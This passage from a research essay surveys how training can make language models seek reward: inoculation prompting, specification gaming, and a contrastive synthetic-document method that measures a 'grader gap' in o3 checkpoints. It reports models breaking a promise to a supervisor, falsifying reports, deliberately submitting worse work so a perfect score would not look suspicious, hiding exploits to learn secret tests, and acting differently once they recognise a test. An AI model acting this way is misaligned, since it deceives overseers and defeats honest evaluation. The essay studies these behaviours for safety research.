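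A simple calculation suggests one reason. If the model gives a cheating example probability p, training on that example raises its log odds in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 0.01 under an ordinary prompt, this factor is 0.99. If a request to cheat raises p to 0.9, the factor is only 0.1, so the model has much less to learn. In line with this account, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better against it. But the requests also worked on the Qwen model, which hadn't cheated in response to any of them before training.

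Wording can make a large difference. In an experiment on sycophancy, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. Inoculation may also hide a trait without removing it. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) could easily bring back misbehaviour in an inoculated model by telling it that it was evil.

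Jose and Stastny tested whether beliefs acquired earlier could replace permission in the prompt. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents in which reward hacking helped developers find and fix weaknesses. The model then praised reward hacking and defended it in arguments. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated views on cheating therefore don't reliably predict what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

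### Before and after reasoning training

Outside researchers can't choose the feedback for commercial models, but they can sometimes compare versions released at different stages of training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) includes such a comparison. The researchers tested models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. In one, a customer service model has to give every customer a link for rating its work, and they measured whether it withheld the link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones. In another, they checked whether an email assistant hid a message suggesting that the user replace the assistant.

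Every leading model the researchers tested exploited at least some of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. All of these models are now fairly old. For the before-and-after comparison, the researchers used four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model always exploited the settings more often than the first, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was about 300% in coding settings and 43% in the others.

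This is evidence that ordinary training, with no planted exploits, can make exploitation more common. The larger rise in coding fits with the training having included coding problems, and the smaller rise elsewhere suggests that only some of the tendency carries over. But the earlier models were sometimes too weak to get far enough in a task to exploit it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, so they don't know whether the models had been rewarded for similar exploits or had only learned a style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to notice.

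Some of the behaviour may occur because the models have no clear alternative. In the data-entry setting, one task file was empty, and models often invented an answer. When the prompt told them to skip any task they couldn't complete, the rate of invented answers fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. A similar option was less effective in the coding setting. Models could give up on a problem with a faulty test, but they often satisfied the test anyway.

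### Flaws that models miss

A flaw in the feedback has no effect on a model that never finds it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to induce cheating using about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The problem descriptions contained clues to the exploits, disguised as ordinary specifications or error messages. Even so, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many apparent cases of cheating were honest attempts with bugs that the faulty tests missed.

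EleutherAI next trained models directly on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each used about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen, though it had learned how to cheat, used fewer than 5%.

The next table compares how models could learn about the exploits before or during reinforcement learning.

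| Models | Source of information about the exploits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B (Golechha and colleagues) | Description in the prompt | Learned to cheat |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B (Golechha and colleagues) | Documents read beforehand | Did not learn to cheat |
| OLMo 3 7B and 32B (Golechha and colleagues) | Documents read beforehand | Learned to cheat |
| GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 (Yudelson and Ivanov) | None, but tasks in an order that encouraged exploration | Learned to cheat |
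| Qwen 3 8B and 14B (EleutherAI) | Clues in the problem descriptions | Learned very slowly, if at all |

GPT-OSS 120B failed to learn known exploits in one set of tasks but discovered exploits on its own in another. Whether cheating is easy to learn therefore depends on the tasks and their order as well as on the model. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover exploits unless documents or prompts described them.

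A hint can determine whether a model finds an exploit during training. Suppose a model stumbles on an exploit once in 10,000 attempts. In a run of 5,000 attempts, it has about a 39% chance of finding the exploit at least once. If a hint raises the rate to one in 100, the run will contain about 50 successful exploits for training to reinforce. Chance also affects when hacking begins. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts involve it. Onset varied with the training method, and even between repeated runs of the same method from the same model.

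Researchers who study how to prevent cheating need it to occur, so they may adjust their tasks until it does. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tuned six small tasks until ordinary training reliably led to a high rate of cheating. This is reasonable for testing a remedy, but the rate of cheating in such tasks can't be used to estimate how often it would arise elsewhere. Failed attempts to produce cheating are also less likely to be published, which makes cheating look easier to produce than it is.

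### Correct feedback and harder cases

Models can also learn the wrong rule from feedback that contains no mistakes. In their sycophancy experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on arithmetic problems for which the user proposed a solution that was always correct. The example replies praised the user, confirmed the solution and then worked through the problem. Every example fit both the rule of confirming correct solutions and the rule of confirming whatever the user proposes. After training, the model often confirmed wrong solutions, both in arithmetic and in other kinds of task.

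Christiano's concern about flawless labels has the same structure, but the rule Gemma learned is much easier to eliminate than a policy of predicting the raters. A few examples in which the model corrects a user would contradict Gemma's rule.

There is also evidence that intended behaviour carries over. The Chatbot Arena reward model was trained on votes on ordinary chat, yet in the corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues, a model trained with it answered questions about long stories more accurately. The honesty training in *Spilling the Beans* also carried over to new settings. In the corrected experiment, however, the grader could read the story and so had a way to recognise a good answer, which makes it an easier case than one where the grader can't check the answer.

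To study that case, researchers could train a model only on easy questions and test it on hard ones that raters often get wrong but researchers can answer. Suppose the raters would answer about 60% of the hard questions correctly, and the model knows enough to answer 90%. An honest model would score about 90%, while a model that predicts the raters' answers would score about 60% and repeat their particular mistakes. The repeated mistakes would be better evidence that the model is predicting the raters than the low score, because a model might also score low if its knowledge was hard to draw out.

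The programming half of Wen and colleagues' experiment comes close to this in one respect. The model earned reward for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, while the researchers measured correctness with the full set, which averaged 34 tests. Success on the simple tests hardly carried over to the harder ones. But the reward also reinforced programs that passed only the simple tests, so the model learned from wrong labels as well as easy ones. A cleaner version would reward the model only on problems where passing the simple tests guarantees a correct program, then test the model on problems where passing them doesn't.

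## Tests of whether models act on beliefs about their grader

A model with the intended goal and a model that seeks reward behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Researchers can often separate two rules by adding training examples on which the rules differ, such as gems of other colours in the maze Cotra described. That works badly here, because a capable reward-seeker would work out what the grader rewards in the new examples and score well on them too. Cases in which the grader is wrong are also hard to interpret, since a model may exploit the error by rote, or fail to exploit it only because it hasn't noticed it.

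In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published a way to measure how a model would have behaved if it had believed something different about its grader.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, that treat a false claim as fact. The researchers then train the model they are studying to predict the text of these documents. Sheshadri and colleagues had used invented documents about reward models in the same way.

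Most of the claims concerned Python style. For instance, some documents described an OpenAI grader that scores code higher when it builds lists with a one-line "comprehension" instead of a for-loop. Both work, so a model has little reason to change its style except to suit somebody's preference. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences, so the model has no example to imitate.

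At first the team implanted one belief at a time, and the test failed. They trained a version of GPT-OSS 120B to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that OpenAI's leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please one authority changed their coding style about as much no matter which authority the documents described, so the team couldn't use the test to identify the one they were trying to please. Similar reasoning could make a helpful model look like a reward-seeker, because if it learned that graders reward comprehensions, it might conclude that users like them too.

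The final version therefore sets the grader against another authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature f and the other authority prefers its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where G is the grader, D the other authority and R the share of outputs that have feature f. If 90% of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. Højmark and colleagues also report the gap in log odds, because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

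The grader gap measures the grader's influence only relative to the developers'. Suppose the model's ordinary log odds of using a comprehension are *c*, a belief about the grader shifts them by *a* towards what the grader prefers, and a belief about the developers shifts them by *b* towards what the developers prefer. The first copy then has log odds of *c* + *a* − *b* and the second *c* − *a* + *b*, so the gap is 2(*a* − *b*). The model's usual style cancels out, as does anything else that affects both copies equally. But the gap is zero both for a model that ignores the grader and the developers and for one that they influence strongly and equally.

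Besides comprehensions, the team used the choice between single and double quotation marks and between two ways of handling errors. They compared the grader with three other authorities, which were the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and the invented EU law. The law was a control, since it should matter little to a programmer. Each copy of the model read about 9,200 documents, half for each of its two authorities.

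### Models with known aims

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, every version favoured the authority it had been trained to please. The version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions.

Results on three other coding tests were less consistent. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions still gave the expected results, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The team points out that the original GPT-OSS also leaned towards the grader, that the user-pleasing version had learned its aim least well, and that training had moved it towards users on all four tests. These explanations are reasonable, though the team came up with them after seeing the result.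 They suggest that the change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more trustworthy than the gap in a single version.

A harder check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The gap on comprehensions, averaged over the grader's three rivals, rose from 33 points in the original GPT-OSS to 86 in the cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This matches Redwood's earlier observation that GPT-OSS learned to seek reward faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly.

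The documents didn't mention the exploits these models had practised, and a preference for comprehensions doesn't help a model tamper with tests. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders. Yudelson and Ivanov, whose cheating models also came from GPT-OSS and Kimi, had described theirs as having learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a model may go along with a grader's preference when doing so has no drawback, yet make little effort to find out what an unfamiliar grader rewards.

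### The gap during o3's training

The team next applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. All four came from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions, and tested them on 14 coding tasks. Ten of the tasks involved a morally awkward situation, such as writing a compliance report for an airline whose sensor readings all exceeded the legal limit, but the team scored only the style of the code.

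On average, the grader gap against each of the three rivals grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Højmark and colleagues put the probability of a real increase at almost exactly 1 in each case. Gaps between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed much less, which is evidence that training didn't just make the model more responsive to any authority it read about.

The increase was clear on the short Python problems but less certain on a set of longer programming exercises, where its probability was only 60% to 81%, depending on the rival. Those exercises were the closest of the 14 tasks to ordinary software work. On a task that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew. The team doesn't know why, but the models may have recalled the implanted beliefs less often on these tasks.

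### A promise to a supervisor

Coding style has no moral importance, so the team also created documents about honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary access, each copy had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and then broke it.

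| What the grader rewards | What the leadership wants | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | Honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | Finishing the task | 24% | 9% |

The gap is 16 percentage points for the early checkpoint and 78 for the late one, or about 0.7 and 4.2 in log odds. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid penalties by falsifying a regulatory report.

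The late checkpoint's honesty depended largely on what it thought would score well. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early checkpoint did, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

Before it was given any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as the copy given documents saying that graders reward finishing the task. Only the documents saying that graders reward honesty changed its behaviour much. The early checkpoint broke the promise much less often after either set of documents, perhaps because any text about honesty and promises made them more prominent. That effect would not change the gap between the two copies if it were equally strong in both.

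In one attempt, which the team chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass its work, decided that it would lose the mark if it failed the tests, and planned the false promise.

### Other explanations for the rise

The late checkpoint might follow the grader more closely because it remembers the documents better. It mentioned the implanted preferences more often in its reasoning. Among the fifth of attempts with the longest reasoning on the ten added tasks, the rate was about 11%, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. When Højmark and colleagues counted only attempts in which the model recalled a preference correctly, the average gap still grew against every rival. But this filter left few attempts to compare, with at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's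 attempts remaining on each of the ten added tasks. The gap also grew among attempts with reasoning of similar length, and when the team measured it in percentage points.

The models' reasoning almost never mentioned what users, the leadership or the EU preferred. This weakens the contrastive design. A model that remembers that graders like single quotes but forgets that the leadership likes double quotes may infer that single quotes are good style and use them for that reason. The second authority was meant to rule out this kind of inference.

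The team's best reply is that what a model remembers can depend on what it is trying to do. The version of GPT-OSS trained to please the leadership recalled the EU's preference every time when given the EU documents alone, but in only 27% of answers when given documents in which the EU's and the leadership's preferences conflicted. On closer examination, the team found that in 18% of answers the model had recalled both preferences correctly and then given the leadership's anyway. If a reward-seeker's memory is selective in the same way, thinking mainly of the grader may be part of seeking reward. But a model could also think mainly of the grader simply because that is the authority it associates most closely with programming. The team suggests testing this with cases where the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide, but hasn't yet done so.

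Models might also have suspected that the documents were false. The team searched about 80,000 outputs with AI judges and read the most suspicious ones. They found one in which a model wondered whether the information about graders was a distraction. The search could detect only doubts that a model wrote down.

### Why the team didn't use a prompt

Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources. When they instructed a model to serve one authority above all others, this test correctly identified that authority. The o3 checkpoints also sided with the grader wherever in the prompt the team put the preferences. But the late checkpoint's gap was not consistently larger than the early checkpoint's, and was often smaller.

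The team's explanation is that a capable model recognises such a prompt as a test and tries to work out what the tester wants. In a few cases, the late checkpoint concluded that the test was about loyalty to OpenAI and deliberately chose the style the grader disliked. GPT-5.5, a newer model with safety training, favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in one set of comparisons. After the team added a short line that made the task look like part of a test, the gaps fell to −9 and −5.

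The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gap whatever its aims were. But the team distrusts the prompt version partly because it didn't show the increase they expected, so the increase found with documents can't by itself prove that documents are the better method. The models with known aims and Redwood's two cheating models are stronger evidence for using documents.

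### Reasoning about scores and watchers

Models' written reasoning provides separate evidence. In a March 2026 study, OpenAI measured how often models metagame, or reason about feedback and oversight outside the task. For example, a model asked to file a safety report might speculate about how an automated judge will score the report.

Metagaming became more common during the same stage of o3's training, on tests of both alignment and ability. One specific sign of it, remarks that a task looked like an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests, although this stage included no alignment tasks. Metagaming also rose on a task where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model developed its own words for its overseers, including "watchers" and "scoreboard", and searched more often for files that might contain the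 grader.

Metagaming differs from reward-seeking because a model may think about its grader and then do what the user asked, or may guess the grader's wishes wrongly. In one test, the model thought about reward more and more during training but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, an AI judge found that the o3 checkpoints mentioned satisfying a grader in about 31% of transcripts and acted to satisfy one in about 40%. If the judge is roughly right, the checkpoints sometimes acted to satisfy a grader without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

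OpenAI also compared the late checkpoint with the released o3, which had been through safety training. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62% to 58%. On a test that gave the model a reason to underperform deliberately, metagaming rose from 24% to 55%, and misbehaviour rose from under 2% to about 11%. On the task of falsifying a log, metagaming fell from 55% to 3% and falsification from 95% to under 1%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model in the log task had acquired better reasons for honesty or had stopped writing the old ones down.

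Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. After manual review, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in one sample and 0.01% of conversations with its coding agent in another. Most users don't give a model anything that resembles a graded exercise.

### An odd number or an even one

Højmark and colleagues describe a toy environment in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards even ones. The late o3 checkpoint reasoned about which kind of number would score better and answered "4".

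The metagaming study tested many variations of this environment. The late checkpoint followed the hint about reward more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3, even when the reward field was renamed or the instructions were reworded. In another variation, the hint was written in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. The late checkpoint decoded the hint by reasoning alone and then followed it.

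A helpful model might take such a conspicuous hint as part of the puzzle and think it was supposed to use it. The researchers therefore told the model, in increasingly emphatic terms, that following the hint would be misaligned. The late checkpoint followed it less often but didn't stop. It also kept following the hint when they warned that people would review its reasoning in every such case. Sometimes it decided that the warning was a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to check.

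A model that cared mainly about people's opinion would presumably have taken that warning seriously. The late checkpoint behaved more like a model trying to satisfy an automatic scorer than one trying to impress a human reader, but its reasoning was often too tangled to support a firm conclusion about its motives.

### Signs inside Claude models

Anthropic used different methods and found similar signs in its own models. Early in the training of Claude Opus 4.8, which was released in May 2026, the model wrote guesses about what a grader might check and adjusted its answers to match. A monitor of the model's internal activity also detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic wrote that reasoning about grading appeared to have "only modest behavioral effects", but called it a trend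 worth watching.

For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic went further and altered the models' internal activity. Using a tool that turns this activity into written descriptions, it found many cases in which a model was aware of a grader but didn't say so, in coding environments whose graders were easy to exploit. Usually the model seemed only to believe that somebody would grade the work, but sometimes it seemed to be deliberately trying to satisfy the grader. When Anthropic suppressed the activity associated with this awareness, three habits that the company believed graders encouraged became less common, and the model's reward in those environments fell.

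Because Anthropic intervened directly, this is better evidence of cause and effect than written reasoning. But the habits were mostly matters of style and presentation, and suppressing grader awareness did not dramatically increase misbehaviour. In the o3 result, by contrast, the model's honesty changed with its beliefs about the grader. The difference may come from safety training, or it may arise because making a model think less about graders is a milder intervention than convincing it that graders reward lies. Anthropic also found that the activity was weaker in ordinary use than in training.

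Some newer models have targeted the grader more directly. During METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In a case Anthropic reported in April, an early version of Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. This is one of the few examples of a model giving up some of its score to influence what an observer would think. Its apparent motive resembles the one Redwood Research describes, wanting things to look good to developers, but the model may have cared about being caught only because it would then have failed the task.

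### A goal or a means to one

None of these tests can determine whether a model values reward for its own sake, because a schemer that wanted to survive training would respond to beliefs about its grader in the same way.

One commenter on the odd-number environment thought that only a model that cared about reward for its own sake would follow such a blatant hint, since a schemer would see that it was revealing itself and that developers could easily train the behaviour out. A researcher who had worked with the o3 checkpoints replied that this assumes the model thought it had something to lose. Nothing in its training so far had punished it for looking misaligned, and it often persuaded itself that nobody would check or that the developers wanted it to be cunning. A schemer that had found reward-seeking useful in nearly every task might also do it by habit, without thinking about its longer-term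 aim each time.

The researcher thought this model was too weak at long tasks to be coherently pursuing a secret long-term goal. The usual way to settle the question is an honest test with a truthful offer of reward, but this didn't work because almost any mention of reward led the model to speculate at length about what the testers wanted it to think. The late checkpoint's behaviour is therefore good evidence that it tracked reward, but it doesn't tell us much about why.

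The two also disagreed about safety training. The commenter believed it had mostly stopped o3 from exploiting graders, and for the right reasons. The researcher agreed that it had reduced the problem, but pointed out that the released o3 still cheated on some tasks and behaved better in some tests because it recognised them as tests. It is still unclear how much safety training removes reward-seeking and how much it only hides it. Højmark and colleagues suspect that a reward-seeker might keep its aim through such training and just learn more about what graders like.

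### How far the results reach

The evidence that the grader gap increases comes from one training run of a model that is now several generations old, and mostly from short programming tasks. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results describe what one stage of training produced, not how a finished product behaves. A commenter noted that the original GPT-OSS, a finished product with safety training, also favoured the grader, so the tendency isn't limited to unfinished models. The same commenter suspected that the documents biased the comparison against the leadership, since it is hard to believe that executives care deeply about quotation marks. This could inflate every grader gap, but it would explain the increase during training only if later checkpoints found the leadership documents harder to believe than earlier ones did. When the team asked an early and a late checkpoint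 to rate the documents' realism, the late one rated the documents about every authority, including the grader, slightly lower.

Finetuning on false documents may change more than the intended belief, and the team didn't compare the original and altered models on a wide range of unrelated prompts. They also had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably. If it found no gap in an unfamiliar model, that could mean either that the model wasn't seeking reward or that the documents had failed to instill the belief. In reply to a reader, one of the researchers said the method might stop working on future models that are better at spotting false information, particularly if developers train them to spot it.

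### From automatic graders to human approval

The grader in the documents was a program that scores code, and the training that widened the gap relied largely on automatic scoring. The tests set what this grader would reward against what people wanted. When the late checkpoint followed the grader, it went against what it had learned that users or OpenAI's leadership wanted, which an approval-seeker would have had reason to respect. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, but the model was not seeking the approval of the people named in the documents.

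The results could still bear on approval-seeking if training strengthens a general habit of finding out what scores well. When a person gives the score, a model with this habit would study that person's opinions, which would look like a desire for approval. The cheating version of GPT-OSS offers some support for this, since it became more responsive to a grader's taste in code after practising tampering with tests. Højmark and colleagues also suggest that a model trained on human ratings might be most sensitive to what is rewarded in conversation.

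But human raters differ from test programs in ways that may weaken the habit. A test gives the same result every time, and a model can sometimes read its code. Human raters often disagree, as InstructGPT's did, so guessing their individual tastes would raise a model's reward less reliably. A request for advice also contains fewer signs of grading than a folder of unit tests. And in conversation, the same reply usually both pleases the rater and helps the user, so training has less opportunity to favour one over the other.

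The contrastive method could test this. Researchers could take checkpoints from before and after training on human ratings, and teach one copy of each that raters reward flattery while users want blunt criticism, and another copy the reverse. If the copies from after training favoured the raters' preferences over the users' more than the earlier copies did, the model would be learning to act on what its raters approve of, even against the wishes of the person it was talking to. One of the researchers behind the method has said that it could probably measure sycophancy, but the team has not explored that use.
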